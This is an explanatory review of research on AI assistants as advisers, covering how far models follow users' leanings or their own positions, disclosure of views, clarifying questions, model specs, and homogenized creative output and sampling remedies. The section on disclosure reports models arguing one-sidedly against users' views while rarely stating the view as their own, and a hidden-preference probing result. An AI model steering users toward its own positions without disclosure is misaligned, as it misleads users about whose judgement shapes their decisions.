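Asking a question helps only if some reply would change the advice. If leaving were better for 95% of people and replies were still 80% accurate, a reply that pointed towards staying would mean only about a 17% chance that staying was better. The assistant should therefore say "leave" whatever the user replies.

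### How far advice follows the model's own choice

A single reply rarely shows whether an assistant is following the user's view or a preference of its own. *Advising or Convincing?* (Pradhan, Fore and colleagues, 2026) separated the two by asking six models the same 220 contested questions, each with two opposing answers and each posed in four framings. There were 50 questions each on public policy, moral dilemmas, social conventions and software choices, and 20 on how far to trust AI.

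In the forced choice, the model had to say which side it would choose. The researchers treat this as the model's own position, meaning its behaviour in the test and not a belief. In the advocacy framing, the user asked for the strongest argument for a given side. In the hypothetical framing, the user had been asked the question, leaned towards one side and wanted help thinking it through. The advice framing was the same, except that the user faced the decision personally, for example as a passenger wondering whether to stand up just after their plane has landed.

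Two other models scored each reply from −4 to 4 according to which side it supported. Let a be the score when the user leaned towards the model's own side and b the score when the user leaned against it, with positive numbers always favouring the model's side. The paper computes

own influence: m = (a + b) / 2

ask influence: d = (a − b) / 2

An assistant that fully endorsed whatever the user leaned towards would have m = 0 and d = 4, while one that always pressed its own position would have m = 4 and d = 0. In one example, a user wants to thank the sender of a group email and is deciding whether to reply to everyone. Claude Sonnet 5's replies scored 2.5 against replying to everyone whichever way the user leaned, so m is 2.5 and d is 0.

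All six models could argue either side on request. In the advocacy framing, d averaged 3.87 and m was close to zero. In the hypothetical framing, the replies followed the user less and the model's own position more. In the advice framing, d was about half a point lower on average than in the hypothetical, and m was roughly the same. The models therefore gave less weight to the user's view when the user had a decision to make, but no more weight to their own.

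The table shows average scores on the policy questions in the hypothetical framing, calculated from the published values of m and d. Positive scores indicate support for the model's own side.

| Model | User leans towards the model's side | User leans against it | Replies with no verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 14B | 3.3 | −2.7 | 25% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 3.1 | −2.6 | 13% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2.9 | −2.6 | 5% |
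| Grok 4.6 | 2.9 | 0.1 | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.0 | −0.4 | 89% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 0.7 | −0.6 | 88% |

Ministral, Qwen and GPT mostly supported the user's existing view, so two people with opposite leanings would get very different answers. Claude Sonnet 5 and Muse rarely reached a verdict, so the same two people would get similar, balanced replies.

When the user leaned against Grok's side, Grok's replies averaged close to neutral, so Pradhan and colleagues' description of it as overriding the user is too strong a summary of its averages. Grok nearly always gave a verdict, so that average probably mixes questions on which it kept to its own side with others on which it followed the user. On cancelling student debt, all six of its replies began with "No", whichever way the user leaned.

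The models also argued least strongly for their own positions on policy. Every model argued more than four times as strongly on the moral dilemmas as on policy. Pradhan and colleagues warn that a person who keeps consulting one assistant could drift towards its positions, and that opinions could converge on those of whichever model people use. The moral results fit this worry better than the policy results, where half of the models mainly reinforced what the user already thought.

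Some of the measured influence is probably just good advice. In the aeroplane example, Claude Sonnet 5 favoured staying seated for both users and pointed out that the seatbelt sign was still on. In another, an executive can secretly read a competitor's confidential plans, and the model advised against it both times, noting that it was probably illegal. A high m on such questions is little evidence of undue influence.

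The study had no separate category for careers and relationships, and every user in the hypothetical and advice framings stated a leaning. Someone who asks "leave or stay?" without stating one may get a different kind of reply. The researchers also used only one English template per framing and had no human ratings to check the model judges against.

### Whether the assistant discloses its position

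Two more models judged whether each response stated a view as the assistant's own. In the advice framing, 15% of responses did, compared with 8% in the hypothetical framing. The advice figure was 50% for Claude Sonnet 5, 18% for GPT-5.6 Terra, 14% for Qwen, 12% for Ministral, 2% for Grok and 1% for Muse. The paper's headline figure, that 85% of replies arguing against the user never mention a view of the model's own, comes from the hypothetical framing, not the advice framing.

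In the hypothetical framing, the models criticised the user's view one-sidedly in 46% of replies when it conflicted with their own position and in 16% when it matched. The criticism can look like neutral help, and users can't see how the model answers someone with the opposite view. Claude Sonnet 5 told the passenger who wanted to stand up that it would "stress-test" that view and then argued for staying seated, but it told the passenger who preferred to stay seated that the instinct was well supported.

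A model can disagree openly with users and still have a low disclosure rate. "No, governments should not cancel student debt at scale" does not count as disclosure because it presents the verdict as fact rather than opinion. Grok's users would almost certainly have noticed that it disagreed with them, but they might have mistaken its opinion for settled fact.

When forced to choose, Muse took a strong position on 73% of the policy questions, compared with 4% for Claude Sonnet 5, but it stated its own view in none of 282 policy replies. Pradhan and colleagues say that Muse generally conceals a strong position. However, the influence of its own preference on its policy replies was 0.04, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a preference that does not affect the reply does the user no obvious harm.

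The researchers also examined the internal activations of the three open-weight models, which are the numbers a model computes as it processes text. On policy questions, a simple classifier used these activations to identify the side Ministral picked when forced to choose. It was 88% accurate, against a baseline of 53%, even though Ministral's replies mostly took the user's side. Pushing Qwen's activations against its own side moved its average score in the hypothetical framing from 1.29 to −1.76, while an equally strong push in a random direction did not reverse its replies. The technique is crude, since at full strength it garbled about half of Ministral's replies. Still, the results suggest that developers can change how much a model's position affects its advice without removing the position.

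### Missing facts and silent assumptions

Some questions are clear but leave out facts the assistant needs to answer them, such as "Should I leave my job?" Others have more than one meaning. "How do I get out of my contract?" could refer to a job, a flat or a phone. An assistant can ask which one the user means, answer for several, state its assumption, or silently pick one. If it always picks employment, everyone gets advice about employment, including people who wanted to leave a flat. Those people can at least see the mistake, but a silent assumption about someone's savings or health is harder to spot.

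*Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, compares replies from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini with the replies its author hoped for. The author wrote four requests for advice and put them to the assistants. The assistants often began a detailed analysis when they could have recognised that they lacked the context for a useful one.

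The assistants did worst with the head of an AI company whose safety team had recommended pausing development. They mostly analysed the strategic situation and said what to do, and rarely asked whether the decision-making process was sound or whether bias might be affecting the user's judgement. With an executive dividing computing power between teams, they gave opinions on the details of an attached document instead of asking about the executive's constraints. When a legislative aide asked which health bills to prioritise, a couple of the assistants mentioned the large potential benefit of a pandemic preparedness bill, but only in passing.

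The request closest to everyday advice came from a product manager at Monzo, a British online bank, who felt "the itch" to do something else. The author rated the answers "Ok" but wanted more questions about what lay behind the itch. The exercise took a couple of days, and the author calls the conclusions very tentative. With only four requests, all written and judged by the same person, it can illustrate a tendency but not show how common it is.

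Counting the questions in assistants' replies would not measure it either, because a question may be part of an argument. In one of Pradhan and colleagues' examples, a user leaned towards making pair programming, in which two people write code together, a small team's regular practice. Claude Sonnet 5 asked what problem the user was solving, then argued in the same reply that the evidence was more mixed than supporters admit. A clarifying question would have left the advice open until the user answered. The judges scored the reply 2.5 towards the model's own side.

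Tests of advice can also prevent models from asking clarifying questions. Artificial Advice, a small project described in its *Methodology*, repeatedly asks models the same question in several wordings and uses another model to reduce each reply to a short answer such as "yes" or "cat". The prompts push for one answer without follow-up questions, and *Methodology* acknowledges that assistants would not normally respond this way. The project also stops sampling early when the answers agree and otherwise continues until some consensus appears, which can make a model look more consistent than it is.

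A better test would give several simulated users the same opening sentence but different circumstances, and let the assistant ask about those circumstances. Researchers could then record how often it asked for the fact that mattered and whether the user's answer changed its advice. An assistant would fail if it asked good questions but gave every user the same advice.

### What developers and outside authors ask for

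OpenAI publishes a Model Spec that describes how it wants its models to behave. It introduced the current version on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. This version is organised around five values, including human agency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

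*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the new version of OpenAI's Model Spec with the previous one. The Spec says that when a question is ambiguous, the model should cover all the readings if it can and ask for clarification as needed. It should also check with users who might not endorse their request on reflection. For example, it can point out to someone about to send an angry email that they might regret it later. But the Spec warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", and says that a prediction of what the user would eventually choose is not the user's decision.

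Covering every reading works well for a phrase with two or three meanings, but the job question depends on too many circumstances to cover, and trying would give every user the same long list. The rule to seek clarification "as needed" matters more here, but it leaves the model to judge when clarification is needed.

Earlier versions of the Model Spec were similarly flexible. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) told models to consider which actions depended on assumptions about the user's goals and to ask clarifying questions "as appropriate". To avoid paternalism, OpenAI made as many rules as possible into guidelines, the weakest kind of rule, which context alone can override. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists the advice to state assumptions and ask clarifying questions as a guideline in the February 2025 version.

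The current Spec also covers memory and past conversations. Mowshowitz summarises the rule as using what is known about a person without overgeneralising from it or overriding the details of the new request. If models followed this, a past preference for secure jobs would inform advice about a new offer without deciding it. They may not follow it yet, as OpenAI says its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", according to *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a report from the German AI news site KIberblick. Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they give little guidance on difficult cases.

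Mowshowitz describes Anthropic's equivalent document, the constitution for its Claude models, as emphasising character and virtue, whereas OpenAI's Spec consists of principles and rules of action. An approach based on character relies more on the model's judgement about when to ask and when to recommend.

Forethought's note includes draft text that a developer could add to either kind of document. It describes the assistant as an adviser and "not a decision-maker", but tells it to give a recommendation when the user wants one and has given enough context. The passage most relevant to the job question states that users "often frame decisions as binary when they're not" and tells the assistant, in those cases, to point out other options, intermediate paths, and ways to get more information or help.

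The draft limits this advice because constant reframing would annoy users. If the question is clear and the assistant has enough context, it should just answer. It has more reason to step back when the decision is consequential or the user's view of it is narrow, and it should consider whether the user would be grateful for the reframing, now or later.

In the author's ideal reply to the product manager, the assistant suggests four directions, including starting a company and part-time consulting, and then asks why the user wants a change. When the user mentions monotony and a desire for meaning, the assistant asks what meaningful work would look like. After two replies the user still has no recommendation, which some people would find tiresome. Everyone who sent the same opening message would also get the same four directions, and the advice would start to differ only when they answered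 the assistant's questions differently.

Forethought also wants assistants to raise important benefits and harms to society that the user may have overlooked, and to do so openly, with a phrase such as "One thing that I'll flag separately". This openness would address part of the disclosure problem in Pradhan and colleagues' results. But if assistants raised the same consideration with every user who asks about careers, they would still push many people in one direction.

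### Whether people follow the advice

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of how 2,302 UK residents responded to advice from the May 2024 version of GPT-4o. That model is now several generations old, so the trial is better evidence of people's willingness to follow an assistant's advice than of the quality of current advice.

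Participants chose health, careers or relationships as a topic. Most then discussed a problem of their own with the model for 20 minutes, while a control group talked about hobbies or interests. The researchers also varied the model's instructions on safety, how actionable its advice should be, and whether it had personal information about the participant.

Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the model's advice. In the control group, which had received suggestions about hobbies, 59.5% said the same. The difference of 16 percentage points therefore indicates the added influence of personal advice better than the 75.6% alone. Both figures are self-reported, and some participants may have said what they thought the researchers wanted to hear.

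The share of people who reported following the advice did not differ clearly between low-stakes and high-stakes recommendations, and it was 62% even among those with the most severe problems. The share was higher for health advice (73.0%) than for career advice (64.8%). Giving the model personal information raised the overall share from 73.6% to 77.7%.

The advice did not make people feel better than a chat about hobbies did. Immediately after the conversation, well-being was 0.09 points lower in the advice groups than in the control group, on a scale that combined several questionnaires. By the follow-up, the difference had shrunk to 0.02, indistinguishable from zero. According to the paper's abstract, advice temporarily reduced well-being, but according to its discussion, both kinds of conversation temporarily improved it. If the discussion is right, the people who talked about their problems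 also gained, but less than the control group.

Participants whose assistant had personal information reported slightly higher well-being at follow-up than those whose assistant did not, but no higher than the control group. The trial had no group that skipped the conversation, so it cannot show whether talking to the model was better than doing nothing. It also cannot show the effect of unfiltered advice, because software replaced potentially harmful messages before anyone saw them. Without the filter, 22 participants would have received at least one such message.

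Luettgau and colleagues found that many users act on what an assistant tells them, so a default recommendation can affect what people do as well as what they read. They did not measure how much the advice differed between people with different circumstances.

### When the same advice is fair

There is a good case for giving people with the same problem the same advice. Two employees with the same savings, health and prospects could fairly complain if an assistant told one to leave their job and the other to stay because of random sampling, or because one of them ended the question with "right?". Consistent advice is also easier to check, since an expert who finds a mistake in a standard answer can get it corrected for everyone. OpenAI gave predictability as one reason for writing default rules into its 2025 Spec instead of having the model derive them from broad principles each time.

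This argument concerns similar cases, but people in very different situations often ask identical questions. One person who asks whether to leave has a year's savings, while another would lose the right to live in the country. An assistant that tells both to leave is consistent only in how it responds to the wording of their question.

Uniform advice also changes how mistakes are distributed. Suppose advice on some question has a 10% chance of being wrong. If 1,000 people consult separate advisers whose mistakes are independent, about 100 of them will get bad advice. If they all get the same answer from one assistant, there is a 10% chance that all of them get bad advice and a 90% chance that none do. The expected number is 100 in both cases, so repetition alone does not make the average result worse. The average result is worse when the standard answer ignores facts that an individual adviser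 would have asked about, because the advice is then wrong more often. It is also worse when the harm to each person grows with the number of people who make the same mistake, as when thousands retrain for the same few jobs.

An assistant can meet much of the demand for fairness without giving everyone the same answer if it asks everybody about the same things and gives the same advice to people whose replies match. Someone still has to decide which differences should change the advice. In Yousefi and colleagues' smoking study, the teenagers' age was a good reason to warn them about the medicines, but not to leave the medicines out of the answer.

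Advice should also depend on what a person wants. Two people in identical jobs may need different advice if one values security and the other is bored. An assistant should change its advice when a user says "I value security", but not when the user ends a question with "right?" "I'm leaning towards leaving" is harder to classify, because it may express months of thought or one bad afternoon. The assistant could ask which it is, and until it knows, neither fully agreeing with the user's leaning nor completely ignoring it is clearly right. Pradhan and colleagues likewise decline to say how far advice should follow a user's leaning.

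## What uniform answers do to the people who use them

Most people in Luettgau and colleagues' trial said they had followed the assistant's advice, so when an assistant gives many people the same answer, many of them may act on it. Researchers have also compared stories, ideas and essays that people wrote with and without an assistant, and found that using one often improves each person's work but makes different people's work more alike.

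### How everyone can gain while the group loses

Suppose ten people each propose an idea for a fundraising event, and the group will use the best one. Working alone, they think of ten different ideas, each equally likely to rate anywhere from 0 to 10 in quality. With an assistant's help they avoid the worst ideas, so quality ranges from 2 to 10. But the assistant suggests the same things to several people, so the ten proposals contain only three different ideas.

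| | Average quality | Different ideas | Expected quality of the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 5 | 10 | 9.1 |
| With the assistant | 6 | 3 | 8.0 |
| With the assistant, if it never repeated itself | 6 | 10 | 9.3 |

The average proposal improves by one point, but the idea that the group ends up using is about one point worse. The last row shows that repetition causes the whole loss. The loss also depends on somebody choosing among the ideas. If ten people each write a birthday poem for a different friend, nobody compares the poems, so their similarity does little harm.

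### The first experiments

In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) studied 293 people who each wrote an eight-sentence adventure story for teenagers and young adults. One group worked alone, a second could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence story idea, and a third could ask for up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories before learning which writers had access to AI.

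Stories from the five-idea group scored 8.1% higher for novelty than stories by people working alone, and 9.0% higher for usefulness, meaning how suitable and publishable a story was. The gains went mainly to writers who had done poorly on the Divergent Association Task, the test that asks for ten unrelated words, while those who had done well on it gained little.

Doshi and Hauser also compared each story's embedding with the average embedding of the other stories in its group. On a scale of 0 to 100, access to one AI idea raised similarity by 0.87 points, and access to five raised it by 0.72. Scores for the unaided stories spanned only 8.1 points, so the increases equal 10.7% and 8.9% of that range. Raters could find a story more novel even though it resembled the others, because each rater read only six stories and could easily miss a plot that was common across the group.

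Doshi and Hauser compare the situation to a social dilemma. A writer who gets better ratings with AI has a reason to keep using it, but the more writers do so, the narrower the range of stories becomes. The experiment's design may exaggerate the narrowing, since the software sent GPT-4 the same prompt for every writer with the same topic. Writers who wrote their own prompts might have received more varied ideas.

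In *Homogenization Effects of Large Language Models on Human Creative Ideation*, Anderson, Shah and Kreminski (2024) studied brainstorming. Their 33 participants suggested improvements to toys and imagined the consequences of impossible events, such as gravity becoming very weak. Each person used ChatGPT for two tasks and, for two others, Oblique Strategies, a deck of cards with prompts such as "Turn it upside down".

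Different people's ideas were more alike with ChatGPT than with the cards (effect size 0.47). Each person's own ideas were about equally varied with either tool, and people produced slightly more of them with ChatGPT (8.4 per task, versus 7.3). They also felt less responsible for the results with ChatGPT, crediting themselves with 48% of the work, compared with 64% with the cards.

Anderson and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT gave similar suggestions to different people, rather than limiting each person to one line of thought. Users can see when their own list is repetitive and add to it, but they can't see anyone else's list. The study was small, and the group difference only just reached statistical significance. The study also had no group working without a tool, so the difference may have arisen because the cards made people's ideas unusually varied.

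In *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, Padmakumar and He (2023) collected 300 short argumentative essays from 38 freelance writers. The writers worked alone, with the base model GPT-3, or with InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained on human feedback. Both models suggested ways to continue the text and supplied about a third of the text in the essays written with them.

When Padmakumar and He reduced the essays to their key points, the average overlap between essays on the same topic was 0.154 for people working alone, 0.158 with GPT-3 and 0.166 with InstructGPT. Only the InstructGPT increase, about 8%, was statistically significant. This fits the evidence that post-training narrows a model's output. The points people wrote themselves were no more alike with InstructGPT than with GPT-3, so the extra similarity came from text the model generated.

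The writers in Doshi and Hauser's study could not copy and paste the AI's text, but their stories still moved closer to its ideas. An assistant can therefore make people's work more alike through the ideas they put into their own words, as well as through the sentences they accept.

### What later studies found

De Rooij and Biskjaer (2026), in *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, combined 19 studies and found that AI assistance made people's work slightly more similar, with an average effect size of 0.33. If similarity scores follow a bell curve, a random AI-assisted piece would be more typical of its group than a random unassisted piece about 59% of the time. The effect was strongest when people had to solve a defined problem, and Dolan (2026), in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*, gives the example of improving public transport.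 A few studies suggested that the similarity persisted in later tasks, but the researchers consider this evidence preliminary.

*The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening*, by Moon, Kushlev and colleagues, compared personal statements from 372,793 US college applicants before and after the release of ChatGPT. The later essays used more varied words but expressed more similar ideas, and raters judged them more creative. Karouzos and colleagues found the same combination of varied wording and similar content in model-written stories.

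A comparison between years can't separate the effect of ChatGPT from that of other changes, such as the US Supreme Court's 2023 ruling against race-conscious admissions, which may have affected what applicants wrote about. But Moon and colleagues also ran three controlled experiments, in which using AI produced the same pattern.

Studies of text written entirely by a model tend to show larger effects. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) cites earlier work by Moon in which human essays added two to eight times as much variety to a collection as GPT-4's essays did. That ratio does not measure how much variety is lost when people write with an assistant's help, because those people also contribute their own ideas.

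Similarity may also increase across cultures. *AI是否正让文化和认知走向同质化* (刘, 2026), a Chinese newspaper article based partly on a *Nature* feature, describes a study of Indian and American writers who used AI autocomplete. Writing became more alike within each country, and the Indian writers' phrasing became more American.

### One assistant or two

*Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a second assistant could prevent the loss of variety. The study analysed essays by 247 people, who each wrote one argumentative and one creative piece with a five-minute limit. Some had no assistant, some had either Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.2 as a general assistant, and the rest had both models, each with its own role. For argumentative essays, for example, one model raised counterarguments and the other focused on logic and evidence.

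A language model extracted the main points of each essay, and the researchers measured how similar these were across writers.

| Assistance | Similarity of ideas | Gain in essay quality (on a 1–5 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.735 | – |
| One general assistant | 0.748 | 0.33 |
| Two with different roles | 0.737 | 0.23 |

Using one assistant made different people's ideas slightly more alike, while using two left them about as varied as using none. The evidence for both differences is modest. When the researchers randomly reassigned essays between groups, a gap as large as the one between no assistant and one assistant appeared 3.3% of the time. A gap as large as the one between one assistant and two appeared 6.5% of the time, which is above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

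The two assistants in the pair differed in both model and role, so the experiment can't show which difference mattered. However, some people in the single-assistant group used Claude and others used ChatGPT, and this was not enough to prevent the increase in similarity. People who used the pair reported feeling overwhelmed or confused most often.

### Whether people will think more alike

In *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought*, Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2026) argue that assistants are standardising language, perspective and reasoning. Their opinion article reviews existing studies and makes predictions, and the evidence is much stronger for language than for reasoning.

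In research on language, models polished Reddit posts, news articles and personal essays. The polishing made the texts more alike in complexity and made it harder to predict an author's age, gender, personality or politics from them.

In one experiment, people wrote with a model that favoured or opposed social media, and their own opinions moved towards the model's. This shows that an assistant can change opinions, but the researchers had deliberately given this one a strong bias. In another study, GPT-3.5 answered the same surveys 1,000 times, and its answers varied much less than people's. Wright and colleagues found that assistants offer a narrower range of claims than web search. These last two findings describe the models' answers, not their effect on users.

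Most of the evidence on reasoning is also about models. In one test, GPT-4o took four times as long to learn to classify vehicles when it reasoned step by step, because it overgeneralised from the usual rule and missed exceptions. This result does not show that people who use such a model start to reason alike. The human evidence comes mainly from the brainstorming and writing experiments. In another study, people who wrote with an assistant showed weaker connections between brain regions and remembered less of their text. Those findings suggest that they made less mental effort, which is different from less variety between people.

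The article mainly predicts a feedback loop in which people adopt a model's phrasing and ideas, their writing becomes training data, and the next models are even narrower. Sourati and colleagues expect groups to become worse at solving problems as a result. They cite older research in which groups whose members reasoned differently from one another did better than groups of the most able individuals.

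They also expect assistants to affect people who don't use them. In Grimmett's *AI may be making us think and write more alike*, a University of Southern California article, Sourati says that people who write differently from those around them would feel pressure to conform. The paper accepts that some standardisation is useful, since too much diversity makes it harder to communicate and coordinate. Polishing text can also protect privacy by hiding clues about its author, but it may also remove early signs of Alzheimer's disease.

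### When AI ideas add variety

Some experiments found no loss of variety, and one found a gain. In *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas*, Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2024) asked 844 volunteers for creative uses of everyday objects such as a tyre or a shoe. Before answering, each person ranked several example ideas. In the control condition, the examples came from earlier participants, so ideas passed along a chain of 20 people. In the other conditions, some or many of the examples came from ChatGPT.

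People's ideas differed more from one another when many of the examples they saw came from ChatGPT than in the control condition. The effect was 0.31 when the researchers labelled the AI ideas and 0.26 when they did not, on a scale where 0 means no difference and 1 means every value in one group exceeds every value in the other. With only a few AI examples, the effect was 0.11 without labels and not significant with them. Seeing AI ideas did not change how creative people's own ideas were, as scored by a model trained on human ratings.

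Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest an explanation. In the control chains, ideas became more alike over time, probably because people built on what they had just seen. AI ideas came from outside the chain and interrupted this process. Doshi and Hauser's unaided writers, by contrast, never saw one another's stories. AI may therefore reduce variety among people who would otherwise work independently and increase it in groups whose members would otherwise copy each other. It may also matter that Ashkinaze and colleagues' participants only saw AI ideas rather than working with an assistant.

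People may also react against text that sounds like AI. 刘 reports that more people now avoid words and sentence patterns that readers associate with AI. The cognitive anthropologist Alberto Acerbi argues that culture is resilient to excessive uniformity and that new local cultures keep emerging even as globalisation reduces the number of languages.

This reaction could restore some variety of style but little variety of ideas. Someone can remove every typical AI phrase from an essay and keep the argument the assistant suggested. The incentives may also be weak, since Moon and colleagues' raters judged the post-ChatGPT essays more creative even when they considered many essays together.

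### Short tasks and long-term effects

Most of these experiments observed people for only a few minutes. Anderson's participants spent eight minutes on each task, and Ashkinaze's spent about two and a half minutes on each response. People who use an assistant for years might come to rely on it more, or they might learn to recognise its usual suggestions and avoid them.

The tasks were also narrow. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) notes that existing studies cover only a few fixed combinations of AI systems, tasks and groups of users. Doshi and Hauser's writers received no extra pay for originality, whereas a novelist or a company designing a product has good reason to avoid doing what everyone else does.

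Moon and colleagues' data cover several years but come from different groups of applicants, so they can show that essays became more alike, but not that any particular person's thinking narrowed. Sourati and colleagues acknowledge that the field lacks studies that follow the same people over time, which are needed to find out whether such changes last or can be reversed.

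## Getting more varied answers by prompting and sampling

People who want more varied answers from an assistant can reword their requests, and developers who call a model directly can often change its sampling settings too. Neither method requires retraining the model, and researchers disagree about how much of the lost variety these methods can restore.

### What sampling settings can do

Temperature flattens or sharpens the probabilities of the next token. Most other settings remove unlikely tokens before one is sampled. Top-k keeps a fixed number of the most probable tokens, and top-p keeps just enough of them to reach a chosen total probability. Min-p keeps every token whose probability is at least a chosen fraction of the top token's. Software often applies the temperature before the cutoff.

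Suppose a model has to name a fruit. It gives apple a probability of 95%, mango 4% and durian 0.01%, and 99,000 tokens that aren't fruits share the remaining 0.99% equally. A temperature of 2 replaces each probability with its square root and rescales the results so they add up to 1.

| Setting | Apple | Mango | Durian | Not a fruit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 95% | 4% | 0.01% | 1% |
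| Temperature 2 | 3% | 0.6% | 0.03% | 96% |
| Temperature 1, top-p 0.9 | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Temperature 2, min-p 0.1 | 83% | 17% | 0 | 0 |

The higher temperature makes durian three times as likely, but nearly all the answers are now nonsense. Min-p removes the nonsense and makes mango more likely than before, but it also removes durian. Lowering min-p to 0.01 would restore durian at just under 1%, because in this example every wrong token is less likely than durian.

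Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models in *Sampling More, Getting Less* and found that real models don't rank tokens so neatly. They took a candidate for the next token, let the model finish the text from there, and had another model judge whether the result was acceptable. Good and bad candidates were mixed together far down the ranking, so a cutoff loose enough to keep the good tokens also lets in bad ones.

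To estimate the lost diversity, the researchers restricted the first two tokens of each answer to candidates that the judge had accepted. Embedding diversity was then 0.40, compared with 0.33 for top-k, 0.29 for min-p and 0.25 for top-p, each at its best setting that kept at least 80% of outputs valid. The scores varied widely within each method, so the ranking is more informative than the exact gaps.

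The losses also compound over a long answer. Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove this for a simplified model in which probability falls by a constant factor from each token to the next most likely one. Suppose an answer has m positions where more than one token would be valid. If nearly every output must be valid, changing the temperature can't raise the effective number of answers above about 1/2^m of the number of valid answers. With ten such positions, the limit is about one in a thousand.

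Sampling can work when the valid answers rank first. Llama 3.1 8B ranked the valid tokens for US states above all others, so a cutoff at exactly the right number of tokens could exclude every invalid answer without losing any valid ones. Ordinary sampling settings don't adjust the cutoff to match that number. Some providers also ignore the temperature a developer requests, which rules out this remedy.

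### The min-p dispute

Jiang and colleagues tested min-p sampling on their open-ended requests, using a value of 0.1 and a temperature of 2. Extreme repetition became less common, but 81% of response pairs still had a similarity above 0.7. In an earlier version of their paper, they concluded that "more generalizable solutions are needed at the model training level". In the current version, they call sampling methods an important part of the solution and training "another crucial component", partly because users shouldn't have to choose the settings themselves.

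Schaeffer and colleagues object that the failure of one sampling method is not evidence that others would fail, and that the Hivemind paper never tested a change in training. They also doubt that min-p increases variety at all. An earlier critique that Schaeffer co-wrote reported that min-p's inventors had left a third of the scores out of their human evaluation. With those scores included, people rated min-p no better than ordinary sampling for quality or diversity.

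Schaeffer's team tested five rewordings of the prompt "Write a metaphor about time" and of the same request for eleven other topics. One rewording asked for a creative metaphor, one cast the model as a poet known for startling imagery, and one told it to work out what most language models would write and avoid that. Across 15 models, every rewording raised embedding diversity on most of the measures. The poet prompt raised diversity the most and produced the shortest responses, so longer responses can't explain its gain.

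The evidence that the rewordings produced more ideas is weaker. Under the strongest rewordings, the most common idea's share of the responses that a language model could classify fell from 48% to about 35%. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, a change that chance could explain, and the share of unclassifiable responses roughly doubled. The rewordings also increased variety within each model's responses more than they increased differences between models. The team did not establish whether response quality declined. Their results show that these measures can change without retraining, but not that a better prompt solves the problem.

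### Asking for several answers at once

The best-known prompting remedy is verbalized sampling, in which the model writes out several possible answers and gives each one a probability. *Verbalized Sampling* introduced it as a way around the typicality bias that the paper blames for mode collapse. The method has three steps:

1. The user adds an instruction such as "Generate 5 responses with their corresponding probabilities" to the request.
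2. The model writes all five in a single reply, each with a number beside it.
3. The user picks one, or software draws one at random, either equally or according to the stated probabilities. To collect more answers, the software repeats the request.

The reasoning is that each form of request has its own most likely reply. In the paper's example, a model asked five times for a joke about coffee gave the same one every time: "Why did the coffee file a police report? Because it got mugged!" A request for five jokes makes a list the most likely reply, and a typical list contains different jokes. Asking for probabilities as well is supposed to make the model imitate the spread of jokes in its pretraining text.

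The stated probabilities are text that the model writes, and they may not match the probabilities from which it samples. Users can still use them to control how varied the answers are, for example by asking for five responses with probabilities below 5%. In the paper's experiments, lower thresholds gave more varied answers.

For a human test, 30 people per task rated how different pairs of outputs were, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

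| Request | Poems | Stories | Jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 1.90 | 2.74 | 1.83 |
| Several answers | 2.07 | 2.76 | 2.93 |
| Several answers with probabilities | 2.39 | 3.06 | 3.01 |

Nearly all of the gain for jokes came from asking for several at once. For stories, asking for several at once had almost no effect by itself, and the gain came from the probabilities.

Verbalized sampling made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as direct requests did, as measured by embeddings. The paper also reports that it recovered 66.8% of the base model's diversity in one experiment, which used poems by the 70B version of Tülu 3 after DPO. The base model scored 45.4% for diversity. After DPO, the model scored 10.8% with direct requests and about 30% with verbalized sampling. Other models may recover more or less.

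On the poem task, quality as scored by a Claude model was roughly unchanged. The basic method did lower the quality of smaller models' outputs. Versions that had the model reason first, or produce its lists over several turns, avoided this loss and improved larger models' writing. Larger models also gained 1.5 to 2 times as much diversity as smaller ones.

To check accuracy, the paper used 40 questions with many correct answers, such as naming a US state. With the method, the models covered more of the correct answers, and almost all their answers were still correct. The paper also tested commonsense reasoning and safety, and concludes that the method harms neither. These results concern models from the generation of GPT-4.1 and Claude 4, so it is important to test the method on newer models too.

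### Tests on newer models

*LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* independently tested verbalized sampling on models from 2026, comparing it with a plain request for 20 responses that "represent diverse instructional values". The table shows the average embedding similarity of the mathematics problems that four of the models wrote, where lower values mean more variety. Problems from a published school curriculum scored 0.347.

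| Model | One at a time | 20 with probabilities | 20 diverse responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.651 | 0.391 | 0.403 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.536 | 0.342 | 0.342 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 0.491 | 0.364 | 0.357 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.528 | 0.430 | 0.512 |

For the three newer models, the two prompts worked about equally well, and Gemini's problems became as varied as the curriculum's by this measure. But much of the new variety was superficial. When the researchers replaced names and numbers with placeholders, 25% to 51% of the two frontier models' gain in wording variety disappeared. Across the models, the share of problems that only ask for a calculation fell from 81% to 64%, still well above the curriculum's 49%. Problems that ask students to analyse someone's reasoning or connect two representations were as rare as before.

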